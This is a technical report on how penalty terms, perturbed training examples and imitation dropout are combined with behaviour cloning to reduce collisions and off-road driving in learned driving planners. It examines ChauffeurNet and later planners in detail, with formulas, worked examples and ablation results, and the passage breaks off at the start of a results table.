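# Penalty terms in imitation learning: discouraging collisions, off-road driving and other unwanted behaviour

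## Why a policy that copies good drivers can still drive badly

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert doing a task, then train a policy (the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next) to reproduce the recordings. In automated driving, the expert is usually a person at the wheel, and each recorded stretch of driving is a demonstration. The approach dates back to at least the late 1980s, when ALVINN, a small neural network, turned camera images into steering commands. Imitation learning is appealing because nobody has to write down what good driving consists of.

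Behaviour cloning is the simplest version and, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the most widely used. It treats driving as ordinary supervised prediction. The data are pairs of an observation o and the expert's action a, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the imitation loss small:

L_imit(θ) = average of ℓ(π_θ(o), a) over all recorded pairs

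Here π_θ(o) is the policy's output and ℓ measures its distance from what the expert did. The output can be steering and throttle, or a path for the next few seconds.

### A parked car and two equal errors

Suppose a human driver in a recording passes a parked car on a narrow street with a gap of 0.4 m. Two policies each predict a path parallel to the driver's and 0.5 m away from it. One path is farther from the car and leaves a gap of 0.9 m. The other is closer and overlaps the car by 0.1 m. Any loss that depends only on the size of the error gives the cautious pass and the crash the same score, because both paths are off by 0.5 m. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) argues that geometric similarity to an expert path does not establish safety, and that demonstrations offer few comparisons with unsafe paths nearby.

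A penalty on clearance breaks the tie. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the open-source driver-assistance model openpilot and adds the term max(0, 0.3 m − d), where d is the clearance around the car's planned footprint. If overlap counts as negative clearance, the colliding path gets a penalty of 0.4, while the wide path and the human's own pass, which has 0.4 m of clearance, both get 0. The wide and colliding paths each have a squared-error imitation loss of 0.25, so with a weight of one on the penalty, their totals are 0.25 and 0.65.

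One might object that the imitation loss already pulls the colliding path back towards the human's, so the penalty adds nothing new. For a policy that could fit the demonstration perfectly this would be right. The penalty matters because of the error that remains. Suppose the policy can choose the gap m it aims for, but lands 0.5 m too wide half the time and 0.5 m too close the other half. Imitation alone gives m = 0.4, and the car hits the parked one on every second pass. With the penalty, the expected loss for m up to 0.8 is

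(m − 0.4)² + 0.25 + ½(0.8 − m)

which is smallest at m = 0.65. The close passes now clear the parked car by 0.15 m. In exchange the average squared distance from the human's path rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. The penalty buys safety with imitation error, and the designer sets the rate of exchange.

### From one prediction to a whole drive

So far the policy has only made predictions, which researchers compare with the recording but never act on. They call this open loop. In closed loop, the policy's actions determine which situations it meets next. If it drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb on the way to the parked car, it reaches a position that the human never occupied, and its training data contain little guidance for that position. This gap between the situations in the data and those the policy's own errors lead it into is called distribution shift.

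*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) restates the classical estimate of how a policy's mistakes accumulate. If the policy errs at a rate ε per step in the expert's situations, the performance gap between it and the expert can grow as T²ε over T steps, because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake and that mistake can affect up to T steps. One minute of driving at twenty decisions a second is 1,200 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can compound even faster for actions such as steering angles. It constructs problems in which disturbances die away on their own and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the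 length of the task.

These are worst cases, and the same paper describes ways to avoid them. The demonstrations can cover a wide enough range of situations, or the policy can commit to several actions at once or sample from a richer distribution. In driving, at least, richer policies have not solved the problem. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large difference between open-loop and closed-loop results for planners built on diffusion and flow matching, two methods that generate a path by gradually refining random noise.

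The most direct measurement comes from *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group as *Lao Siji*. It tested six released driving models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of the models had also been tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes, and they planned 86 to 95% of turns there successfully under a strict rule. When all six models drove the simulated turns themselves, they passed 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule.

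Part of the experiment isolates distribution shift. When the researchers placed one of the models at the human driver's recorded positions inside a junction, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames. From positions the model had reached by its own driving, its plan left the corridor in 12% of frames. Small heading errors were enough to cause failures. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry, in a direction that depended on the model, made the tested models fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed. When each plan was corrected for the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, about half of the failed turns succeeded.

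### Whether a closer copy is a better driver

More data does not always fix bad driving, though it and a better fit are the natural remedies. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reported that 30 million examples were not enough. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) then studied the limits systematically in the CARLA simulator. The expert was a program that always obeyed the traffic rules and never crashed, so bad demonstrations could not explain the failures. The best policy completed 97% of routes in an empty town and 42% in dense traffic. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, it completed 90% and 24%. Training on ten hours of demonstrations gave better results than training on a hundred in most of the tests.

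One cause is known as the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still for the next moment, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. After stopping, it often failed to start again, and more data made this worse. On the narrow street, such a policy could brake behind the parked car and stay there.

Those models are now old, but newer comparisons also give little reason to trust offline fit as a guide to driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven planners and compared each planner's displacement error with its score when it drove. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score. The negative correlation means that planners with lower error tended to score better, and seven planners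 are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing a planner by its displacement error.

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, makes the comparison clearer by keeping the data and the network design fixed. His best cloned policy reached a low imitation loss, yet succeeded in 17.3% of 1,000 unseen scenarios and collided in 31.1%. A policy trained on the same recordings with a hand-designed reward succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. This is a preprint by a single researcher, and the cloned policy overfitted somewhat, which may explain part of the difference.

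There is also serious evidence that lower displacement error goes with better driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models at Waymo that differed only in scale. As computing power grew, both displacement error and the number of closed-loop failures fell. They suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models that differed in architecture and training objective as well as size. Their definition of failure slightly favours their result, because it partly measures imitation. A run fails if the policy causes a collision or travels much further or much less far than the human did.

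The two sets of findings are compatible. Within one model family, a better fit reduces harmful and harmless errors together, but at any level of fit, the imitation loss penalises a 0.5 m error towards the parked car as much as a 0.5 m error away from it.

### Three routes for unwanted behaviour

Collisions and other infractions can enter a policy in three ways, and a penalty does a different job in each.

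The most common problem is that the demonstrations contain almost no bad driving. Competent drivers almost never crash, so the data contain nothing that marks a crash as bad, which is information a penalty can supply. The data also don't show the approach to a crash. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that an expert rarely comes near a rule boundary, so a model trained on the expert's logs has no examples of doing so. Adding demonstrations can even increase collisions. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes a robot that learned to move among obstacles by adversarial imitation. In this method, the training signal comes from a classifier trained to tell the robot's behaviour from the expert's. With few demonstrations, the robot kept well clear of obstacles but often failed to reach its goal. With more, it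 copied the expert's direct routes through the clutter and collided more often, which the paper attributes to the lack of an explicit collision penalty.

Demonstrators also break rules, and a policy that copies them faithfully copies the violations too. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) uses the traffic around the recording car as extra demonstrations and acknowledges that some of those drivers may be unsafe. An infraction check on the recordings can measure how often violations occur. A penalty for a violation contradicts the demonstration that contains it, so the designer has to decide which takes priority. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues noticed that the human's position occasionally crosses a lane line, and they left the lane penalty out of the training samples that follow the human's position because it would have made the policy too rigid. The second version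 of NAVSIM similarly does not penalise a violation that the human driver also committed.

The last cause of bad driving is the artificial data that engineers add to teach recovery. They take a recorded path, push the car off its line and add a smooth way back. Bansal and colleagues shifted the car by up to half a metre, which on the narrow street is enough to turn a 0.4 m gap into a 0.1 m overlap. The policy is then given a collision to imitate. They kept such examples so that their penalties would have collisions to act on, but gave them a tenth of the weight of real examples to avoid teaching the policy to drive that way.

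### The objective, and its neighbours

Most of the systems that combine imitation with penalties minimise some version of

L(θ) = L_imit(θ) + λ₁P₁(θ) + λ₂P₂(θ) + …

Each penalty term P grows when the policy's behaviour includes one kind of unwanted event, such as a collision or a departure from the drivable area, regardless of what the expert did. Each weight λ sets how much imitation error the designer will accept to reduce that event. Overlap or missing clearance can serve as P because it changes smoothly with the path, which gives gradient training a direction for improvement. A count of collisions would be useless in ordinary gradient training because small changes to the path usually leave the count unchanged.

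A penalty also needs no demonstration. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues train partly on situations for which they have no correct path, using clearance as the main guide. The penalty improved a policy that had no other source of correction, but it added no measurable gain once a teacher program with access to the map supplied recovery paths, so a penalty is sometimes a substitute for better examples.

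Several other devices serve similar ends.

A hard constraint forbids an outcome, however far the policy must depart from the human's driving to avoid it. Suppose a careless human passed the parked car at 0.1 m. With squared error and a penalty weight of 0.2, the best compromise is a gap of 0.2 m, still inside the 0.3 m margin. A hard constraint would require 0.3 m. Such constraints are easiest to impose on the policy's actions. For example, the network used by Guillen-Perez cannot output a steering angle beyond 0.8 radians in either direction.

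A reward is a numerical score for behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the total over time. Guillen-Perez rewards progress along the route and subtracts points for discomfort and for a time to collision below 2.5 seconds. A penalty on a predicted path applies directly to that path. With a reward, training can also attribute a collision to a steering error made several seconds earlier.

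A data filter changes which examples the policy copies. Kieto let a simulator's autopilot drive, checked which manoeuvre it had carried out, and kept only runs that fitted the plan. Discarding every pass closer than 0.3 m would remove careless drivers from the parked-car data, but the two predicted paths would still be tied.

Rules can correct a policy's output at run time without changing its training. The *Lao Siji* system passes its planned path through rules that cap the speed, based partly on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In a test of 433 scenes, about 35 scored zero, mostly because of collisions or leaving the road. Without the speed limit based on the vehicle ahead, 103 scenes scored zero.

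### Fidelity, realism and robustness

A penalty can improve a policy on one measure and worsen it on another, so this report distinguishes fidelity, realism and robustness. Fidelity is how closely the policy matches a particular recorded path. The usual metric is average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions along the path. Realism is how closely the policy's behaviour resembles human behaviour overall. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, describes this as a match between the distribution of behaviour a model generates in closed loop and the distribution of the recorded data. Robustness is a low failure rate in situations that are rare in the data or absent from it.

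On a narrow street, some drivers squeeze past, some swing wide and some wait for oncoming traffic. A policy that does each of these about as often as people do is realistic, yet it scores poorly on fidelity whenever it waits and the recorded driver went. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the penalising of valid alternatives as one structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

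An exact copy of a human's driving can still fail when the traffic changes. HUGSIM, one of the simulators in *LaWanle*, inserts extra vehicles into most of its recorded scenes. When Gao and colleagues replayed the human's original drive in HUGSIM, it scored 0.88 in scenes without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 in scenes with them, because a recording does not react to other vehicles.

A policy can also avoid collisions but make too little progress. Of the eight planners for which Wang and colleagues had full data, SafeDrive had the best collision and road-keeping scores but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which they attributed to penalties for driving too slowly. In the *Lao Siji* comparison on HUGSIM, the original openpilot model had the best collision score of seven systems but completed only about 22% of its routes because it often stalled. Gao and colleagues designed their clearance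 penalty so that a policy cannot reduce it by braking, because the penalty can push a planned path sideways but cannot shorten it.

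## ChauffeurNet: penalties taught with synthetic mistakes

Pairing penalties with synthetic mistakes goes back to ChauffeurNet, a neural network that Bansal and colleagues built at the self-driving-car company Waymo in 2018. They began with plain behaviour cloning. The cloned policy followed lanes and stopped at stop signs, but on a narrow street it could drive into a car parked at the side, or get stuck behind it even where there was room to pass.

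Waymo's researchers wanted a remedy that did not require people to demonstrate driving from awkward positions. *Learning to Drive* (2018), the company's own account of the project, explains that they also wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, which needs an accurate model of how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave. So they kept their recordings, altered some to include mistakes, and added penalties for those mistakes.

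The training set has 30 million examples according to the paper's abstract and about 26 million according to its data section, and the text equates each figure with about 60 days of continuous driving. The smaller figure is probably the exact one, because 60 days at one example every 0.2 seconds, the network's time step, comes to 25.9 million. The team had removed long periods of standing still, as well as motorway driving, for which the network's view of the road ahead was too short.

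### What the network takes in and what it predicts

Separate perception software finds the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights around the car, and ChauffeurNet receives a stack of drawings of the scene from above instead of camera images. Each drawing is 400 by 400 pixels at 0.2 m per pixel, so it covers a square 80 m wide. The car is always at the same point, with 64 m of view ahead, 16 m behind and 40 m on each side.

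One drawing shows the map, with lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs. Others show the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, the car's outline and boxes for other road users over the past second. Another shows the car's positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots.

The network uses this stack to predict the next two seconds of driving in ten steps. At each step k it produces a waypoint and a heatmap. For the waypoint, it assigns each pixel a probability that the car's position will fall there. These probabilities add up to one, and the system picks the most likely pixel and refines the position within it. The heatmap, B_k, gives the probability that some part of the car's body will cover each pixel. A car 4.8 m long and 2 m wide covers 24 × 10 = 240 pixels, so a heatmap with little uncertainty has values near one on about 240 pixels and near zero everywhere else.

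A controller converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration. The heatmap feeds into the network's next prediction and is used in the training losses, but it does not steer the car. The imitation loss compares the waypoints, the heatmap, and a predicted heading and speed with the recording.

Drawings also make artificial mistakes easy to create. A program can move the car half a metre to the left by redrawing the scene. With raw camera input, it would have to generate the view from the new position, which no camera recorded.

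### Three losses that measure overlap

The collision loss multiplies the heatmap by a mask, Obj_k, that is one on every pixel where another road user is at step k and zero elsewhere. It then averages over the picture, whose width and height in pixels are W and H:

L_collision = (1/WH) · Σ B_k(x, y) · Obj_k(x, y)

The on-road loss does the same with the area outside the road, using a mask that is one on the road:

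L_onroad = (1/WH) · Σ B_k(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

For the geometry loss, a program draws a smooth curve through the target waypoints, as thick as the car is wide. The loss counts whatever part of the predicted box falls outside that band:

L_geom = (1/WH) · Σ B_k(x, y) · (1 − Geom(x, y))

If the predicted box overlaps a parked car by 0.4 m along its whole 4.8 m length, the overlap is a strip of 2 by 24 pixels. If the heatmap assigns a probability of 1 to all 48 pixels, the collision loss is 48/160,000 = 0.0003. With a probability of 0.5 for each, the loss is 0.00015.

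These numbers are small. A waypoint prediction that gives the correct pixel a probability of one half has an imitation loss of −ln ½, or 0.69, which is about 2,300 times the loss for the scrape. Training depends on the gradients of the losses rather than their values, so this ratio does not measure the collision loss's influence, but it does suggest that two groups of losses with equal weights may not have equal influence.

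The collision loss also has no safety margin. A confident heatmap that misses the parked car by one pixel adds nothing to the loss, whereas the clearance penalty in *Lao Siji* starts at 0.3 m. Any margin in ChauffeurNet comes from copying human drivers or from blurred edges in the heatmap.

Unlike the collision and on-road losses, the geometry loss depends on what the expert did. It penalises leaving the expert's path but not being early or late on it, so it is in effect an imitation loss without the timing. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless group it with the other two under what they call environment losses, along with two prediction tasks that share the network's features. In those tasks the network forecasts where other road users will go and marks which parts of the image are road.

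The incentive to keep moving must come almost entirely from the imitation loss, although ChauffeurNet states in its abstract that the added losses encourage progress as well as discourage bad behaviour. None of the five formulas for the added losses contains the car's speed or the distance it covers, and a car standing still on its own line incurs no overlap loss.

The architecture also suggests that the penalties affect the driving only indirectly. All three overlap losses act on the heatmap, while the controller follows the waypoints. The network does record each chosen waypoint before it predicts the next heatmap, but it chooses the waypoint by taking the most likely pixel, an operation that passes no useful gradient back. The penalties can therefore change the waypoints only through the layers that both outputs share. A network could in principle learn to draw a box beside the parked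 car and a waypoint that runs into it, because nothing forces the two outputs to agree. *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later fixed this by computing the penalties from the waypoints themselves.

### Manufacturing the mistakes

On the original recordings, the collision loss soon stops having any effect. Early in training, the network's predicted boxes are scattered across the image and some overlap other objects, so the loss provides a gradient. The expert never hit anything, so once the boxes settle near the expert's, the overlaps stop and the loss falls to roughly zero. It stays there even if the policy would crash when driving for itself, because training never puts the policy in the situations where that would happen. Waymo says it does not want its expert drivers to create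 those situations by climbing kerbs or nearly crashing just to show a network how to recover.

Bansal and colleagues therefore altered the recorded paths. They took a stretch of driving with the car's current position near the middle and kept its start and end fixed. They randomly shifted the current position by up to 0.5 m along each axis and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees in either direction. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the three points and discarded any curve too tight for a car to drive.

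ChauffeurNet kept the perturbed paths that hit something or left the road. On the narrow street, one random sideways shift in ten is large enough to make the car overlap the parked one. Changing the heading can have a larger effect. When a car 4.8 m long and 2 m wide turns by 10 degrees about its centre, its corner moves about 0.4 m to the side, which is enough to close the human driver's gap without any shift. Perturbed examples therefore supply many overlaps throughout training.

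### When the example to copy is a crash

When an altered path runs through the parked car, the imitation loss rewards the network for copying the crash while the collision loss penalises it. Perturbed examples carry a tenth of the normal weight, which limits their influence on the policy. But if the reduced weight applies to every loss in the example, the imitation and collision losses keep the same strength relative to each other.

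The formulas show which side wins. Take a single pixel of the parked car that the altered path runs over. The example marks it as covered by the policy's own car, so if the heatmap gives it probability B, the imitation loss there is −ln B and the collision loss is B. Both carry the factor 1/WH, which can be left out. With equal weights the sum is

B − ln B

and it keeps falling until B reaches 1. The best prediction is a certain collision, exactly as it would be with no penalty. Halving the weight on imitation gives B − ½ ln B, which is smallest at B = 0.5. Even then the waypoint has its own imitation loss that points into the parked car, with no penalty acting on it directly.

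An equally weighted penalty can shift the prediction towards safety where the examples disagree, although it cannot override a clear demonstration. Suppose that among examples the network cannot tell apart, half have the car covering the pixel and half do not. Imitation alone leads to B = 0.5, and adding the collision loss lowers it to about 0.29.

Bansal and colleagues' answer was to switch the imitation loss off for a random half of the examples, which they called imitation dropout. The whole objective is

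L = w_imit · (sum of the imitation losses) + w_env · (sum of the environment losses)

with w_env fixed at 1. For each training example, a random draw sets w_imit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. When it is 0, the network gets no reward for putting its waypoint or its box where the altered path has them. Some pull towards the demonstrated line survives, because the geometry loss stays on.

Dropping the imitation loss on every example would not work, because a heatmap of zeros, which amounts to predicting that the car will be nowhere, brings all three overlap losses to zero. Dropping it on only half the examples prevents this. The imitation loss still requires a box on the other half, and the drawings don't show which half an example belongs to.

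Imitation dropout sets the weight on the imitation losses to 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Over many examples, the objective is therefore the same as with a constant weight of 0.5, and a network that minimised either perfectly would drive the same way. If dropout produces a better driver, the reason must lie in how training proceeds. One possibility is that a training step on a dropped example follows only the environment losses, whereas every step under a constant weight balances them against the imitation losses. The paper offers no explanation, and it lists alternatives to imitation dropout among the things still to investigate.

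### Five models on three tests

To find out which parts mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained five models, adding one ingredient at a time. All five used past-motion dropout, a safeguard against a different shortcut. The network's input includes the car's own recent path, and in the recordings a car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down. A network can therefore learn to stop at a stop sign only when the path shows that it is already braking, and then in closed loop it never begins to brake. Past-motion dropout hides the path in half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so the network has to find the reason for stopping in the rest of the input.

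All the models, including the plain cloned one, did well on the simple tests of stop signs, red lights and lane following. They differed in three harder tests. Each test, simple or hard, had 20 scenarios, so the table gives the percentages that Bansal and colleagues report as runs out of 20.

| Model | Training | Parked car: passed / collided / stuck | Displaced on a curve: recovered | Slow car ahead: slowed / collided / stuck |
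|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Behaviour cloning with past-motion dropout | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed examples | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

In the parked-car test, the researchers placed a vehicle on the right shoulder of a two-way street, at four locations, and started the policy at five different speeds. The cloned model, M0, usually failed. M1, trained with perturbed examples as well, no longer got stuck but crashed about as often. M2 added every penalty at full weight and collided in 12 runs, three more than M1. That difference is too small to show that the penalties did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Halving the weight on imitation brought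 collisions back down to nine. Only M4, the model with imitation dropout, passed reliably. It collided twice, and the researchers point out that at the highest approach speeds there may not have been time for anyone to steer around the car.

The results were different when the car had to recover from a displaced start. The researchers placed it on the approach to a bend, off its line and pointing the wrong way by varying amounts. M0 never recovered. M1 and M2 recovered only in the ten runs with lower starting speeds. M3 and M4 recovered every time, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the environment losses having more relative weight. Again, the penalties made no visible difference until the weight on imitation was reduced.

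With a slow car ahead, the ranking of M3 and M4 reversed. M3 slowed down correctly in all 20 runs and M4 in 17. In the two runs where the difference in speed was greatest, M4 tried to swing around the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road. The chart appears to count these runs as stuck. This behaviour fits M4's training, which left out the imitation loss half the time and so did less to teach it a human driver's patience. The collision loss also doesn't penalize a close pass.

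The comparison between M3 and M4 is the most interesting in the table because their objectives agree on average. In the parked-car test, M3 collided nine times and M4 twice. If the two were equally good drivers and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. But the runs are not fully independent, because they come from only four places, and the paper does not report repeated training runs, which would show how much two copies of the same model can differ. The advantage of dropout over a simple change of weight is therefore plausible, but it rests on a difference of seven collisions, and M3 did slightly better in the slow-car test.

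Bansal and colleagues credit M4's success in passing the parked car to the collision loss working together with the perturbed examples. But M2 added all five environment losses at once, including the geometry loss and the two prediction tasks, so nobody can tell from these results how much of M4's improvement is due to the collision loss. The argument that the collision loss needs artificial crashes is a good one, but the ablation did not test it, because no model had the penalties without the perturbed examples.

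To check whether M4 reacted to the right cues, the researchers also ran it in 20 scenarios with stop signs in the drawing and again with the signs erased, then did the same with other vehicles. In every scenario, it stopped when the sign or vehicle was there and drove on when it was not. Hiding the car's past motion therefore seems to have worked, at least for these two cues.

### A worse copy that drives better

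In open-loop tests on 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, M0 had a lower displacement error than M4, although M4 drove far better in simulation. Bansal and colleagues concluded that open-loop tests can mislead and that closed-loop tests are essential.

The test examples came from competent drivers who were correctly positioned on the road, and M0 had trained only to copy such driving. M4 had received the imitation loss on only half its examples and had also learned to handle situations that were not in the test. It therefore copied this easy driving somewhat less closely than M0, but it had become more robust in ways the test could not measure.

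A second open-loop comparison supports this reading. The team measured displacement error again on perturbed examples, in which the car starts away from its path. This time M0 did worse than M1, which had trained on such examples, because M0's predictions veered off instead of returning to the path. M1 also recovered from displaced starts in simulation, while M0 did not. Open-loop error can therefore detect this weakness if the test set contains situations that expose it, but recorded expert driving mostly lacks them.

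M4 differs from M0 in its perturbed examples, environment losses and imitation dropout. Any of these could have raised its error on ordinary driving, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the penalties alone. The paper compares only M0 and M4 on that data, so the effect of each change is unknown.

### Later tests of the same parts

The most useful independent check of the techniques ChauffeurNet used alongside its penalties is *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, by Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023). They trained a series of planners on nuPlan, a public collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with its own closed-loop simulator, which scores planners from 0 to 100. None of their planners used penalties, so the study isolates the effect of the inputs and perturbations.

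Giving planners the car's past motion harmed their closed-loop driving, as Bansal and colleagues had feared. Planners that received this history scored about 90 in open loop but only 57 to 61 in closed loop, in traffic that replayed the recording. A planner that received only the car's current position and heading scored 81 in open loop and 86 in closed loop. Bansal and colleagues found the same reversal between M0 and M4, but here it came from a change of inputs. Even without the history, a planner could take a similar shortcut from its current speed, acceleration and steering angle. Randomly hiding those values during training, much as past-motion dropout hides the trail, raised the closed-loop score of the planner that had all of them from 83 to 86.

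Perturbation had mixed results. For the planner with only position and heading, perturbed examples raised the closed-loop score from 72 to 74. When Cheng and colleagues also redrew each scene so that it was centred on the displaced car, the score rose to 86. In use, a planner's view is always centred on its current position, so training examples centred on the old position look different from anything it will meet. ChauffeurNet's drawings keep the car at a fixed point, which should have given it this correction without extra work. Perturbation with all the corrections made no real difference for a planner that received its own history (it scored 65.8 without perturbation and 65.1 with it).

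Cheng and colleagues found evidence against one part of ChauffeurNet's method, the use of artificial return paths as training targets. Their score was 86 when they kept the expert's original path as the target and let the controller correct the small offset at the start. It fell to 81 when they used an artificial path that led the displaced car smoothly back to the expert's line. They suspect that the artificial paths do not resemble the way people drive. ChauffeurNet used artificial return paths throughout and never compared them with the alternative.

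Zhou and colleagues, who supplement random perturbation with examples generated from the policy's own driving, point out that the engineer picks the distribution of random shifts, and the policy's own errors may be quite different. A policy that tends to cut corners, for example, will be off its line in one direction and mostly on bends, whereas ChauffeurNet's training shifted the car equally in all directions.

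Even so, *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* still describes perturbing the expert's path as the established response to missing data, and cites ChauffeurNet for it. More kinds of systems can now use the method. In 2018 it depended on simple drawings, but newer software can reconstruct a recorded scene and render what the cameras would have captured from a displaced position. *RAP* (2025) uses a method that needs less computation for planners that work from camera views. It shifts the recorded path sideways and lengthwise, adds random noise, and redraws the scene in simplified three-dimensional shapes. Together with views from the positions of other road users, this yields more than 500,000 training samples.

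### On the test track

After the simulations, the team put M4 in a real car. According to Waymo, ChauffeurNet replaced the main planning software in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan and drove it around the company's private test track. Bansal and colleagues described this as driving "in the real world" in their 2018 preprint and "at our test facility" in the version published in 2019.

The clips on Bansal and colleagues' supplementary page show the minivan following a curved lane, stopping at stop signs and making turns. The paper gives no distances, failure counts or comparison with another model for the track test. Apart from the turns, even M0 handled these manoeuvres in simulation, and no clip shows the van passing a parked car. The track test shows that the network could drive a vehicle smoothly in closed loop with real perception and control software. The evidence that penalties and dropout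 made it safer comes from the simulated scenarios.

Bansal and colleagues describe several limitations of the network. Its view extended 40 m to each side, which was too short for merging at T-junctions, and 64 m ahead, which was too short for turning off a fast road. It did not handle U-turns or dead ends, which would have required more training data. It sometimes planned turns whose radius made them impossible to complete. It occasionally got stuck when edging past obstacles at low speed, which is unsurprising because a stationary car incurs no penalty. In rare and unfamiliar situations it could be too aggressive, for instance by trying to overtake a slow vehicle, as M4 did in the ablation.

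ChauffeurNet also describes, but does not test, a way to add hard constraints. Because the network assigns a probability to every pixel before picking a waypoint, a program could exclude pixels that would break the speed limit or fall outside a permitted region, then pick from the rest. This would constrain the waypoints directly at run time, which the training penalties do not do.

According to the paper, ChauffeurNet was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and Waymo did not replace its existing planner with it. That planner at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning about many possible moves, and Waymo had refined it over 10 million miles on public roads. The company saw more immediate uses for parts of the network inside that planner or as realistic simulated drivers. Bansal and colleagues expected that shifting recorded paths by half a metre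 would not be enough for merging and other situations in which road users respond to one another, and they named trial-and-error training in simulation as the next step.

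## Penalties computed on a planned path: the Feedback Synthesizer, VAD and later planners

ChauffeurNet applied its penalties to a heatmap, but the car followed a separate list of waypoints, the positions it should reach at fixed times over the next few seconds. Many later planners output only waypoints, so the penalty has to act on those, and its gradient has to give the direction in which to move them.

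Drawing the planned car as a filled rectangle and counting the pixels it shares with a parked car fails for the same reason as counting collisions. If the pixels are 0.2 m wide, moving the car by a centimetre usually changes none of them and occasionally changes a whole row at once. Engineers can avoid this by drawing the car with soft edges or by measuring distances instead.

### A drawing with soft edges

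In 2021, Zhou and colleagues at Baidu drew the car with soft edges. Their network outputs steering and acceleration for ten steps of 0.2 seconds, and a layer containing the equations of a simple car model turns these into positions, headings and speeds. During training, a rasteriser turns the car's shape at each step into pixels. The rasteriser is differentiable, meaning that each pixel's brightness changes smoothly with the car's position and heading. It draws the car as three blurred spots (two-dimensional Gaussians) in a row along its length, and each pixel takes the value of whichever spot is brightest there.

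Suppose a spot has brightness 1 at its centre and fades sideways as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. At a pixel of a parked car 1.2 m from the centre, the brightness is exp(−1.2²/2) = 0.49. If the plan moves 0.1 m further away, the brightness falls to exp(−1.3²/2) = 0.43. Gradient descent therefore moves the plan away from the parked car, and the gradient passes back through the car model to the steering commands.

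The drawing then takes the heatmap's place in overlap losses like ChauffeurNet's, added up over the ten steps. There are four masks, for obstacles, areas off the planned route, areas off the road, and red lights. The whole objective is

L = L_imit + λ_task · (P_obstacle + P_route + P_road + P_signal)

where L_imit compares the planned positions, headings and speeds with the human driver's. As in ChauffeurNet, training drops the imitation loss for some randomly chosen examples.

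The blur also creates a safety margin. The side of a 2 m wide car is 1 m from its centre line, so the parked car in the example clears it by 0.2 m but still adds to the penalty. To test whether this helps, Zhou and colleagues cut the spots off at the car's outline and changed nothing else. The planner then passed 34 of 70 test scenarios instead of 39. It collided more often and was more likely to stay stopped after a light turned green. They suspect that the overlap between the blur and the red-light mask had helped the network learn why the car was standing still. A difference of five scenarios between two trained models is weak evidence, but no other comparison in the paper changes only the penalty.

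### Mistakes taken from the policy's own driving

The paper takes its name from the way it generates training mistakes. Like Bansal and colleagues, the team shifted recorded paths at random. They then added a feedback synthesizer, which looks for the errors that the policy really makes. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the human recordings.
2. Start from a recorded moment and let the policy drive for a few steps (five, or one second, in the main experiment).
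3. From wherever the car ends up, fit a smooth path that a car could physically follow. Discard the case if no such path exists.
4. Add these situations and paths to the training data, and train again.

The Feedback Synthesizer adapts DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert demonstrates what to do in situations the policy gets into. Curve fitting replaces the expert, which makes the process fully automatic. The policy therefore learns to recover by imitating artificial paths, which Cheng and colleagues later found to be worse targets than the human's original path. One round added about 465,000 frames to the 250,000 recorded and 400,000 randomly altered ones.

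The team tested the planner in closed loop on 70 simulated scenarios of 30 to 90 seconds. Colliding, leaving the road, speeding, violating a traffic light or arriving too late each counted as a failure.

| Model | Training or change | Passed, of 70 | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
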